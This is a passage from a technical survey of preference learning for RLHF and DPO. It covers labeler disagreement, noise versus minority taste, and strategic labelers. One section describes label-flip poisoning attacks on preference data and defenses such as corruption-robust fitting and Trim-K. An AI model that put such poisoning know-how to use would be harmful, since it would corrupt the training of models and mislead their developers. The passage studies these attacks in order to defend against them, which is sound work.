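Suppose 80% of people want the stressed worker to get the consoling reply and choose it with probability 0.9. The other 20% have the reverse taste and choose it with probability 0.1. The consoling reply's share of the votes is

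$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$$

Now suppose that everyone chooses the consoling reply with probability 0.9, but one label in five is flipped at random. The consoling reply gets a vote when a labeler chose it and the label was not flipped (0.8 × 0.9), or when a labeler chose the practical reply and the label was flipped (0.2 × 0.1). These again add up to 0.74. The 0.2 is a share of people in the first case and a probability of error in this one.

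With the flip rate set to 20%, the debiased loss fits a probability of $(0.74-0.2)/(1-0.4)=0.9$ in both cases. This corrects the errors in the second population, but in the first it fits the majority's preference and ignores the minority's. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model equally likely to give either reply, the trained model's share of practical replies falls from 26% under ordinary DPO to 10% under the debiased loss.

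Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out everything that could lie behind such a vote. They score a label as +1 for one response and −1 for the other, and give each labeler an average score $m$ for the comparison, as if the labeler could answer it many times. Three quantities describe the population:

- $\mu$, the mean of $m$, is the overall direction of preference.
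- $\tau$, the variance of $m$ between people, is the persistent disagreement.
- $\alpha$ is the share of answers in which the labeler has no preference but must choose anyway, which the model treats as a coin toss.

Anonymous votes determine $\mu$ and nothing else. Every combination that satisfies

$$\alpha\le1-|\mu|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tau\le1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

fits the same votes. A 74% share means $\mu=0.48$, so $\alpha$ can be as high as 0.52. In that extreme case 48% of people want consolation, nobody prefers the practical reply, and the remaining 52% toss a coin. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that any test based on the votes alone must be wrong at least half the time in one of two such populations, however many votes it uses.

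The table applies their formulas to the three populations.

| Population | Votes for consolation | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice gives different answers | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed tastes, 80% to 20% | 74% | 38% | 18% | 0% |
| One taste, 20% random flips | 74% | 38% | 38% | 0% |
| 48% want consolation, 52% have no preference | 74% | 38% | 26% | 52% |

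### Evidence that could break the tie

Collecting more labels from different people only measures the first two columns more precisely. Asking the same people again adds the third column. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate of disagreement between people, minus the rate at which people contradict themselves, equals $\tau/2$. About a hundred retests would usually be enough to tell 18% from 38%. Letting people abstain adds the last column. In their simulations, a rule that chose between removing noise, personalizing and asking for more information needed both retests and the option to abstain to work reliably. The simulations used 512 anonymous labels per comparison, while many real datasets have one.

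Retests separate stable answers from unstable ones, but a stable answer can still be a mistake. A labeler who remembers a mistaken answer may repeat it. If nine labelers in ten miss a factual error, most of them will probably miss it the next time too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a related problem, in which labelers interpret the instructions differently. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive and another actionable. The first would choose the consoling reply every time and the second the practical one, although they might agree if the instructions said which was meant. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing labelers about how they understand the criteria, since consistency checks cannot detect these differences in interpretation.

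Knowing who gave each label helps when each person judges many similar pairs. If everyone sees ten pairs that each offer consolation or a plan, opposed tastes would lead most people to choose consolation about nine times and the rest about once, while random flips would lead nearly everyone to choose it about seven times. This depends on people's tastes carrying over from one pair to the next, and a labeler who follows a bad rule or acts in bad faith also answers consistently. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, notes that two-way choices can provide too little information to separate subpopulations and reports proposals for richer feedback.

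Knowing who gave which label helps least with the people who disagree most. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used 46 datasets to test 15 algorithms that predict how individuals rate texts. For each standard deviation increase in how often a labeler disagreed with others, the squared prediction error rose by about 2.5% of the squared rating range. Labelers who had supplied more ratings were not significantly easier to predict. Someone who answers at random also disagrees with others often, and no algorithm can predict random answers, so the result does not show that unusual tastes are hard to learn. Asking the labelers to rate the same texts again would show how many of the dissenters were consistent.

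Labelers can also explain their choices. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), labelers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and wrote down why. In a second round, months later for some of the work, they judged whether their own and other people's explanations made sense. One label counted as an error because the labeler who gave it no longer accepted their own explanation, even though other labelers did. This method catches mistakes that people recognize on reflection, but it took each labeler about five minutes per item for 500 items. *EVADE* (2025) explores using language models to generate and validate the explanations, which should take less of people's time. But a plausible explanation from a model shows only that someone could have had a reason for the label, and the labeler may have had none. Judging whether one sentence follows from another also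 has stricter standards than choosing between consolation and advice, where people can defend almost any answer.

### What response times add

Response times carry information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary at $+b$ or $-b$, and the person picks the matching option. The average speed of accumulation, $v$, equals the difference in utility between the options. The probability of choosing the first option is then $\sigma(2bv)$, as in Bradley-Terry, and people with stronger preferences tend to answer faster.

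If all labelers share the same boundary, the method recovers the average preference from anonymous choices and response times. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that choices alone cannot do this. With opposed tastes, the majority's reward gap is $\log9\approx2.20$ and the minority's is −2.20, so the average is $0.6\times2.20\approx1.32$. DPO fits a gap of 1.05 to the same votes, and the debiased loss fits 2.20.

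However, response times do not reveal mistakes. In this model, the time depends on the strength of a preference, not its direction. Everyone in the population with opposed tastes and the population with random flips has an equally strong preference, so if the flips happen after the decision, the two populations produce the same votes at the same speeds. The method would give 1.32 for both, which is wrong for the population with random flips. It could distinguish both from a lukewarm population in which everyone chooses consolation with probability 0.74, since those people would take about 26% longer on average. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on choices between sooner and later payments. It would be harder to apply to long chatbot replies, because much of the response time is spent reading.

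### What studies of disagreement have found

*Diverging Preferences* provides the most direct evidence about language models. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements by cause and found the causes below, in addition to length and errors in the responses. The figures are percentages of the sampled disagreements, and one disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
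| Prompt open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | 16 | 0 |
| Choice between two refusals | 20 | 0 |
| Choice between complying and refusing | 5 | 4 |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4 | 4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. Their categories support a weaker conclusion, because they describe prompts and responses, and none covers labeler error. If a tired labeler clicks the wrong button on a pair where one reply is much longer, someone looking for a cause will attribute the disagreement to length. The disagreements in the first row are also hard to classify as taste, because two people who read a prompt differently may agree on what they would want under each reading.

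Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used data better suited to testing the error explanation. HateXplain contains 20,148 social media posts. Three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Among 950 contested test posts, 42.6% had votes for both hate speech and offensive but none for normal. Muhumuza and colleagues read this as a sign that people draw the line between offense and hatred in different places. But careless labelers would also confuse neighboring categories most often, so this pattern fits either explanation.

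The highlighted words are more informative. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of words both labelers highlighted by the number at least one of them highlighted. When two labelers chose different labels for one of these posts, the overlap was at least 0.5 in 58.2% of cases. It averaged 0.586 for pairs who disagreed and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, a difference easily explained by chance. Some people highlighted identical words and still chose different labels. This is good evidence that they noticed the same parts of the post, but weaker evidence about why they chose differently, since a labeler can find the slur and then misremember how the instructions define hate speech.

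Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three labels per post they cannot separate real differences of threshold from noise, and that a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post. Three people drawn from any of the populations in the first table would split two to one 58% of the time, so anonymous votes cannot show which population they came from.

Knowing who gave each label did not help the classifier in this study either. A model with a separate output for each of 106 labelers was right on 54.5% of the contested posts, compared with 57.9% for a model trained on majority labels. However, the researchers averaged the separate outputs before scoring them, which discards much of the information that the labelers' identities had added.

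Some datasets record how strongly a labeler prefers a response. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked whether these ratings predict agreement between labelers in HelpSteer3, where strength is rated from 1 to 3. For each comparison with at least three judgments, they set one aside. If the remaining labelers all favored the same response, the researchers averaged those labelers' strength ratings and checked whether the judgment they had set aside favored it too.

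| Average strength among the others | Judgments set aside | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Strong preferences are therefore easier to reproduce, at least where the other labelers already agree. But perfect agreement on almost 4,000 judgments is surprising, and may partly result from how the dataset was cleaned. The public version of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, leaves out examples with high disagreement. If HelpSteer3 was filtered in a similar way, some of the disagreement was removed before the audit.

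Strength ratings also do not separate the reward gap from $q$, the amount of noise in people's judgments. The probability of a choice depends on the gap divided by $q$, so a gap of 1.39 with $q=1$ and a gap of 2.77 with $q=2$ both give 80%. Khorasani and colleagues say their audit cannot distinguish a larger gap from less noise. It also cannot show whether the remaining 3.65% of dissenters made slips or have unusual tastes, because both should be more common when two responses are close.

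### Treating errors and unusual tastes alike

Some researchers recognize the distinction but choose not to make it. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train image generators on people's choices between pictures, and define "minority samples" to include both mistaken labels and valid but uncommon tastes. They asked 25 people about one pair of fantasy illustrations. Eighteen preferred the picture that the dataset records as the loser, and the other seven agreed with the recorded label. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, tries to reduce the influence of such labels just as it does for mistakes.

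It compares several copies of the model, the current one and averages of earlier ones. Let $\ell_m$ be how much more copy $m$ favors the chosen image over the rejected one than the reference model does. The method computes

$$u=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_m(\ell_m)}_{\text{instability}}\times\underbrace{\Big(1-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\sigma(\rho\,\ell_m)\Big)}_{\text{disagreement with the label}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad W=\frac{1}{1+k_1u}$$

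where $M$ is the number of copies, $\rho$ and $k_1$ are constants, and $W$ is the weight of the label. With $k_1=10$, a label with $u=0.1$ gets half the normal weight. The method also demands a wider margin on labels with a low $u$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call the two factors inter-annotator stability and intra-annotator confidence, although both come from copies of the model and use no information about annotators. Because the method multiplies them, a label that all copies reject by the same amount has $u=0$ and keeps its full weight. The researchers describe the score as catching either large disagreement or large instability, but the product is large only when neither factor is small.

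The Adaptive-DPO paper tests its method by flipping labels at random and calls the results synthetic minority data, though it acknowledges that real minority labels are distributed differently. With 20% of the labels flipped, the smaller of its two models scored 0.00 under DPO and 0.34 under Adaptive-DPO on ImageReward, an automated score of how much people would like an image. Without added flips, DPO scored 0.16 and Adaptive-DPO scored 0.43. The debiased loss reached only 0.20 on the unflipped data, and the paper takes this as evidence that ordinary noise correction cannot solve the minority problem.

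These are sizable gains, and they may satisfy a developer who wants one widely liked style. But random flips don't reflect anyone's taste, so the first test measures only resistance to errors. The second relies on automated scores that reflect broad preferences, and such scores rise when a model gives up an uncommon style for a popular one. Neither test measures how well the model serves the seven people who liked the other picture.

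### Labels with no preference behind them

The argument so far has assumed that each label records a preference, perhaps wrongly. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels record none. They draw on a long line of survey research that includes a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types:

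- Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no view and reply because someone asked.
- Constructed preferences are views that people form on the spot from whatever the question makes salient.
- Measurement artifacts come from failures of the task, such as unclear criteria or careless reading.
- Genuine preferences stay fairly stable across time and wording.

They looked for inconsistency in PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, both on scales of about 100 points. When the same person judged two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of PRISM cases and 35.7% of PluriHarms cases. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

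Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 inconsistent scores given to identical replies in PRISM, and attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. These are shares of the inconsistent scores, not of all labels. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of the content, because they count an inconsistent score as a non-attitude when the reply gives no plausible basis for a preference. It is therefore unsurprising that they classified all the inconsistencies on generic greetings as non-attitudes.

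A person's scores can also change while their preference stays the same. Someone who gives two replies 60 and 70 on Monday and 80 and 90 on Friday has used the scale inconsistently but preferred the same reply both times. Pairwise comparisons record only that preference.

A stronger reply from defenders of ordinary training is that Bradley-Terry already treats choices as random, so it can represent someone who picks the consoling reply three times out of four as having a weak preference. People with no preference add equal numbers of votes to both sides, which shrinks the reward gap without changing its direction. In the population where 52% toss a coin, a model that always consoles satisfies the 48% who want consolation and does the others no harm. In the population with opposed tastes, the same model gives one person in five the reply they don't want. Training on a 74% share may therefore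 do less harm if some of the votes come from people with no preference than if every vote reflects a real one.

An unstable choice can also mean that both replies are good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three replies as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two replies. If forced to pick one of those, the same people might well have chosen differently on different days. But the 79% figure is weaker support than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting that share at random would still have given about 80% of prompts two or more majority-approved replies. Participants also wrote a justification for each rating, which is better evidence that they had real views.

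Ghafouri and colleagues accept the random-choice reading for many constructed preferences, but say it fails when answers vary with something the model should not learn, such as wording or the order of the replies, because such effects don't cancel out. Their main evidence is that inconsistency in PluriHarms goes with lower harm ratings. The more consistent half of the labelers rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This may partly reflect the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so severe raters would look more reliable even if they were no more attentive than others. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent labelers would produce a better reward model.

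## What changes if some labelers are assumed to be hostile or strategic?

Removing inconsistent labelers does not remove people who lie consistently. The two labelers who chose the practical reply may have made a mistake, they may be attackers who want stressed users to get cold answers, or they may only want slightly more practical advice and pretend to hate consolation because they expect to be outvoted.

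Careless, hostile and strategic labelers call for different defenses. A careless labeler's mistakes are partly random, so more data helps. An attacker can study the data and the training method before choosing which labels to falsify, so researchers usually assume only a limit on the number of false labels. A strategic labeler wants a model that suits their own taste, and a developer can try to design the training so that lying doesn't help them get it.

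### A limit on the number of false labels

The corruption budget is the largest share of the comparisons that an attacker may falsify. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024, revised 2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, gave the first provable guarantees for RLHF on a fixed dataset under such a budget. Their attacker sees all $N$ comparisons and may rewrite up to $\varepsilon N$ of them, including the responses as well as the labels. The defense works as follows:

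1. It fits the reward to whichever share $1-\varepsilon$ of the comparisons the reward explains best, alternating between choosing those comparisons and refitting.
2. It draws a confidence set around the fitted reward and optimizes the policy for the worst case in that set, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao do, but with a reinforcement learning algorithm that also tolerates corrupted data.

Step 1 discards the comparisons that fit worst, which are the dissenting ones, as DORO does with its outlier fraction. If two labelers in ten dissent, a budget of 10% drops one of them, and the reward gap rises from 1.39 to $\log 8\approx2.08$. A budget of 20% drops both, and the gap grows until it reaches whatever limit the developer has set on rewards.

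The guarantee bounds how far the policy's reward falls short of the best policy's. It depends on which features of the responses the comparisons cover.

| Condition on the data | Bound grows as | Cut in corruption that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| The comparisons vary in every feature (no confidence set needed) | nearly $\varepsilon$ | about 2-fold |
| They vary in the features that matter for the target policy | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for small $\varepsilon$ | 16-fold |
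| They satisfy a different condition on the target policy's average features | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 4-fold |

None of these bounds falls to zero as the data grow, since the attacker can falsify the same share of a larger dataset. The condition in the first row, that the coverage constant be at least $5\varepsilon$, is also strict. When single replies are described by $d$ features and the feature vector has length at most 1, the constant cannot exceed $4/d$. A budget of 10% is therefore possible only with eight features or fewer, far too few to describe what people want from a chatbot. Mandal, Nika and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work.

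### Discarding the comparisons that could do most harm

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend DPO against an attacker who may reverse up to $K$ labels but cannot change the text. They assume a log-linear policy, which gives each response a score that is linear in fixed features $\psi(x,y)$. For such a policy, reversing a label changes that comparison's gradient by

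$$\beta v_i,\qquad v_i=\psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)$$

whatever the current parameters are. The developer can therefore calculate the possible damage $s_i=\beta\|v_i\|$ for every comparison before training starts.

Trim-K deletes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them but reduces their weights, most of all for the highest scores. Neither version is designed to find false labels. Reversing a label changes only the sign of $v_i$, so the score is the same whichever reply the labeler chose. If the ten people judged the same pair, all ten comparisons have the same score, and the two dissenters are no more likely to be dropped than the other eight.

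This treats minorities better than deleting the labels that fit worst, but it has a different drawback. The pairs with the highest scores are those whose replies differ most in their features, and groups of people may disagree most about those pairs.

The main theorem bounds the difference between the gradient on attacked data and the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data. With $s_{(j)}$ as the $j$-th highest score, the difference is at most

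$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

The first fraction bounds the bias from deleting good data, and the second bounds the effect of false labels that remain. If training stays in a bounded region, dividing the total by a measure of the loss's curvature gives a bound on how far the final parameters can move.

The formula is weaker than it seems, because ordinary, undefended DPO has a better one. Reversing $K$ labels shifts DPO's gradient by at most $\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is one of the terms above. Trim-K can still do better in practice if the deleted comparisons resemble the rest. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds do not rank the methods.

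The test of the defenses used 160,000 comparisons of posts from an online forum, with 30% of the labels reversed. The policy used 384 numbers summarizing each text, so it was far simpler than a language model. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained policy and one trained on the original labels.

| Method | Flips on the highest-scoring comparisons | Flips aimed at a chosen target policy |
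|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.155 | – |
| Trim-K | 0.018 | – |
| Soft version | 0.064 | – |
| DPO with a penalty for moving from the reference | – | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | – | 0.118 |
| Soft version with the same penalty | – | 0.123 |

The middle column is the easiest possible case for Trim-K, because the attacker falsified the kind of comparison that Trim-K deletes. In the last column, where the attacker had a different aim, trimming reduced the distance by only 9%. At budgets below 20%, the data and accuracy lost to the defenses could outweigh the damage from the attack. The developer also has to guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, Trim-K discards more good data.

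### Why tolerating 10% corruption can silence an 8% group

Suppose a developer has a large set of anonymous labels, and 8% of them favor practical replies over consoling ones. Perhaps 8% of people sincerely want practical advice and nobody has tampered with the data. Or perhaps everyone wants consolation, and an attacker has rewritten 8% of the labels to look exactly like those that a minority wanting practical advice would give.

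A method that tolerates 10% arbitrary corruption must handle the attack, in which case the right model always consoles. If the minority is real, the data are identical, so the method trains the same model, which doesn't reflect the minority's preferences at all.

In practice, guarantees allow some error, which leaves the minority a little influence. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives the practical reply. This is the share of replies that nobody wants if the minority is fake, and the share in which its members get the reply they prefer if it is real. If a method guarantees at most 2% unwanted replies under attack, a real minority also gets its preferred reply at most 2% of the time. A worst-group method would set $q=0.5$ for two opposed groups, so an attacker with 8% of the labels could make half the replies wrong for everyone.

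A group keeps some protection if its share of the labels is larger than the share an attacker could have falsified. If 25% of all labels favor practical replies and an attacker could have falsified up to 10% of all labels, then sincere labels favoring practical replies make up at least 15% of the total.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved a closely related limit for classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions about members of two groups. They measure unfairness by the difference between the groups' shares of favorable decisions. An attacker controls a random share $\varepsilon$ of the data, and the smaller group makes up a share $g$ of the population. For any learning algorithm there is a problem on which, with probability at least one half, the attacker increases the unfairness by at least

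$$\min\left\{\frac{\varepsilon}{2g(1-g)(1-\varepsilon)},\,1\right\}$$

Their proof also uses two populations that the attacker makes indistinguishable, so collecting more data does not help. The table gives the increase as a difference between the two shares.

| Corruption | Group is 8% | Group is 20% | Group is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

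Konstantinov and Lampert also show that the attacker can do much of this without reducing accuracy. With 10% corruption and an 8% group, the most accurate classifier available can have an excess difference of 0.625, so a developer who checks only accuracy would not detect the attack. These worst cases use specially constructed problems, and real datasets may be easier. But the researchers give algorithms whose error matches the limit up to a constant factor, so the dependence on group size is not an artifact of the proof.

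The data in that theorem include a column for group membership, but it doesn't help because the attacker can rewrite it. Knowing which account gave each label isn't enough either. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) studies systems in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a server. The server can trace each update to its device, but it can't distinguish a malicious device from an honest one with unusual data. The paper proves that this causes an error that further training cannot remove.

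Stronger information can remove the limit. If the developer checks that each account belongs to a different person and caps the number of labels per account, one attacker can no longer supply 8% of the data alone, though eight attackers in a hundred labelers still could. If the developer also verifies who belongs to the group and can assume that at most 10% of each group is hostile, sincere members supply at least 7.2% of all labels and attackers in the group at most 0.8%. A method that corrects for corruption within each group can then recover what the group wants.

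The developer could also ask a random sample of people whose identity and independence are known. If about 8% of them choose the practical reply, the minority is real.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) instead assumes a limit on how much honest participants differ from one another, and says no meaningful guarantee is possible without one. This assumption makes attackers easier to resist, but it does not help a group whose preferences differ from others' by more than the limit.

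### Labelers who exaggerate

A strategic labeler has no wish to damage the model. In Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each labeler $i$ has their own reward function and may answer as if they had a different one. A training method $\pi$ is strategyproof if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i\big(\pi(\mathcal D_i^*,\mathcal D_{-i})\big)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[J_i\big(\pi(\tilde{\mathcal D}_i,\mathcal D_{-i})\big)\big]$$

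for every labeler, every false reward function and every possible set of answers from the others. $J_i$ is the average reward that the trained policy earns under labeler $i$'s true reward function. $\mathcal D_i^*$ contains honest labels, $\tilde{\mathcal D}_i$ contains labels that follow the false reward function, and $\mathcal D_{-i}$ is everyone else's data. In other words, honesty is always at least as good for the labeler as lying.

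Their examples show how existing methods fail this test. Suppose replies vary in warmth and practicality. A mixed reply scores 0.5 on both, while a purely consoling one scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on practicality. The first labeler cares only about warmth, but can pretend to dislike practicality as strongly as they like warmth. The second labeler cares only about practicality in the first two rows below, and gives each quality half the weight in the last two.

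| Objective | First labeler's report | Value of mixed reply | Value of consoling reply | Model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | honest | 1 | 0.75 | mixed |
| Highest total reward | exaggerated | 0.5 | 0.75 | consoling |
| Highest reward for the worst-off | honest | 0.5 | 0.375 | mixed |
| Highest reward for the worst-off | exaggerated | 0 | 0.375 | consoling |

Exaggerating raises the first labeler's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 under both objectives. The second labeler's reward falls from 0.5 to 0 under the first objective and to 0.375 under the second. The worst-off objective, which MaxMin-RLHF uses, gives people a particular reason to exaggerate, because anyone who seems badly off enough decides the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when a method maximizes total reward, a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, reduce that total from nearly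 its maximum to nearly zero.

Both of these methods estimate how strongly each labeler feels. Ordinary training on pooled labels leaves less room to exaggerate, because each label records only which reply the person chose. In the table, the first labeler prefers the consoling reply to the mixed one, and exaggerating would not change a single firm choice between them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof if labelers always choose the reply they prefer and the deployed model faces the same mix of questions as in training. The model then behaves, on average, as if it picked a random labeler for each question and followed that person's choice, so a false answer could only move it away from what the labeler wants.

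That result depends on the model choosing between two given replies in the proportions it learned. The proof doesn't cover DPO with a small $\beta$, which makes those proportions far more extreme. A chatbot also chooses among many replies, and in that case pooled training follows the Borda count, which labelers can manipulate once there are three options. Even with two options, a labeler whose honest choices would vary gains by always choosing the reply they lean toward.

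### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ labelers earns at most $1/k$ of the best possible total reward, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. According to this theorem, when there are at least three options, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose from only two options. The version for rules that use chance also allows random mixtures of these two kinds of rule.

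Ten labelers might each have a favorite reply that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, while all ten value a compromise reply at 0.99. Choosing one person's favorite gives a total value of about 1, and choosing the compromise gives 9.9. A method that reliably picks the compromise must rely on labelers' reports of how much they like their second choice, and they can lie about that.

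Wojtowicz and colleagues studied a strategyproof rule that follows a randomly chosen labeler on each question. In the worst case, it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, for example when a small group feels strongly and the majority weakly prefers the opposite. Real disagreements may be milder, as they found only a limited loss on four datasets of human choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. In the chatbot data, with 2,387 people and preferences reduced to 15 features, some people still did worse than if the model had chosen at random.

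To get around their own impossibility result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that rewards are linear in known features and that a policy can adjust the average of every feature independently. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has three steps:

1. It fits each labeler's feature weights separately and draws a confidence set around them.
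2. It takes the median weight across labelers for every feature, and repeats this for all the values the confidence sets allow.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest reward under the least favorable set of medians.

The median removes the benefit of exaggeration. If five labelers weight warmth at −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 2, the median is 0.5. When the fourth claims a weight of 9 instead of 0.9, the average rises from 0.52 to 2.14 but the median stays at 0.5. Claiming a negative weight would lower the median to 0.2, further from the 0.9 this labeler wants.

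Whether lying helps a labeler depends largely on the assumption about independent features. In the table above, the first labeler benefited from lying because the consoling reply gained warmth by giving up practicality. If a policy could maximize both at once, that labeler would have nothing to gain by lying.

With $n$ comparisons per labeler and $d$ features, the most that a labeler can gain by lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Some gain is possible because errors in the estimated weights can change the median. The gain also depends on how well the labeler's own comparisons cover every policy that a lie might produce. With $k$ labelers, the bound on lost welfare has one term that shrinks as $\sqrt{d/k}$ and another that grows as $k\sqrt{d/n}$. If the number of labelers doubles, each has to judge four times as many pairs to keep the second term constant, so the total number of comparisons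 rises eightfold.

The $\sqrt{d/k}$ term depends on a lemma that the median approaches the average as labelers are added. This holds for symmetric distributions, but not for every distribution the lemma is supposed to cover. Suppose eight labelers in ten give consolation a weight of 1 and two give it −5. The average is −0.2, so the policy with the highest total reward avoids consolation. The median is 1, so the algorithm chooses a policy that consoles. Adding more labelers in the same proportions changes neither number. Using the median prevents the two labelers from swaying the result by exaggerating, but it also disregards how strongly they feel when they report it truthfully.

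Developers could instead pay people for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that elicit honest opinions when no right answer is known, including one that rewards agreement with other people. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Rewarding agreement would also give the two dissenters a reason to report the majority's preference instead of their own.

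### Does broader representation weaken robustness?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue that no RLHF system can represent diverse values, resist attacks and remain practical to train all at once, which they call the alignment trilemma. In their opening example, a company adds labelers from Tokyo to a pool from San Francisco. The new labels make the data less consistent, so the company regularizes the reward model more strongly, which pulls it back toward the majority. That can happen, but only because the company chose a method that treats disagreement as noise.

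According to the abstract, the paper proves the trilemma, and combining the first two goals takes a number of operations that grows exponentially with the complexity of the context. However, the paper contains only what it calls an informal statement of the trilemma and does not derive the exponential bound. It also gives no calculation or experiment to support its claim that robustness collapses once about 5% of the labels in a diverse dataset are corrupt. Its limitations section refers to "complexity sketches" and acknowledges the lack of empirical validation.

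The definitions don't support the argument either. The paper calls a policy representative if the reward model accurately estimates its average value across the population, so a policy that serves only the majority can qualify. Estimating an average also takes relatively few people. If values lie between 0 and 1, about 18,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate one policy's average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Choosing among many policies takes more data, but population size still doesn't matter. The paper puts the requirement at 10 to 100 million samples.

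Its claim that worst cases are too hard to compute is about unrestricted sets of attacks. Worst cases are easy to compute for many of the sets researchers use, such as KL balls and limits on reversed labels.

A weaker version of the claim has better support. The more that honest labelers differ from one another, the more easily an attacker can pass as one of them, and the results on distributed learning show that this can cause an unavoidable error. The error comes from missing information, so even unlimited computation could not reveal whether the minority in the 10% and 8% argument is real, though a modest sample of verified people could.

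Broader representation can make a system more robust. In Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem, an attacker with 5% of the data can force an unfairness of 0.36 when the smaller group's share is 8%, but only 0.16 when its share is 20%. Recruiting more members of a small group therefore reduces the unfairness an attacker can force, provided that the developer can verify that the new labelers belong to that group.

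## What does protecting the worst-off group assume about groups?

Even after a developer has recruited members of a small group and verified who they are, ordinary training counts each of their labels once, so a group that supplies 8% of the labels has roughly 8% of the influence. Methods that protect the worst-off group instead train the model to do better for whichever group has the highest loss or the lowest reward, regardless of its share of the labels. These methods require a record of who belongs to which group and a measure of how badly each group is doing. Both are harder to get from preference labels than from the tasks researchers developed these methods for.

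### Groups that nobody has identified

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues studied services such as speech recognition, which usually keep no record of their users' demographics. Users who get poor results tend to leave, so the next round of training data contains fewer people like them, and the next model does even worse for those who stay. In one simulation, two groups started out equal in size, and the model was similarly accurate for both. Chance fluctuations grew under ordinary training, and after 500 rounds one group had almost disappeared from the data.

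The remedy Hashimoto and colleagues propose is DRO over a chi-squared ball, which only requires the developer to guess the smallest group's share $\alpha$. No kind of data point can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common in a group of that size as in the whole population, which limits how much the group can differ from the population. Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which makes the worst-case loss over the ball at least as high as any group's average loss. Lowering that worst-case loss therefore protects every group, an aim they take from the philosopher John Rawls.

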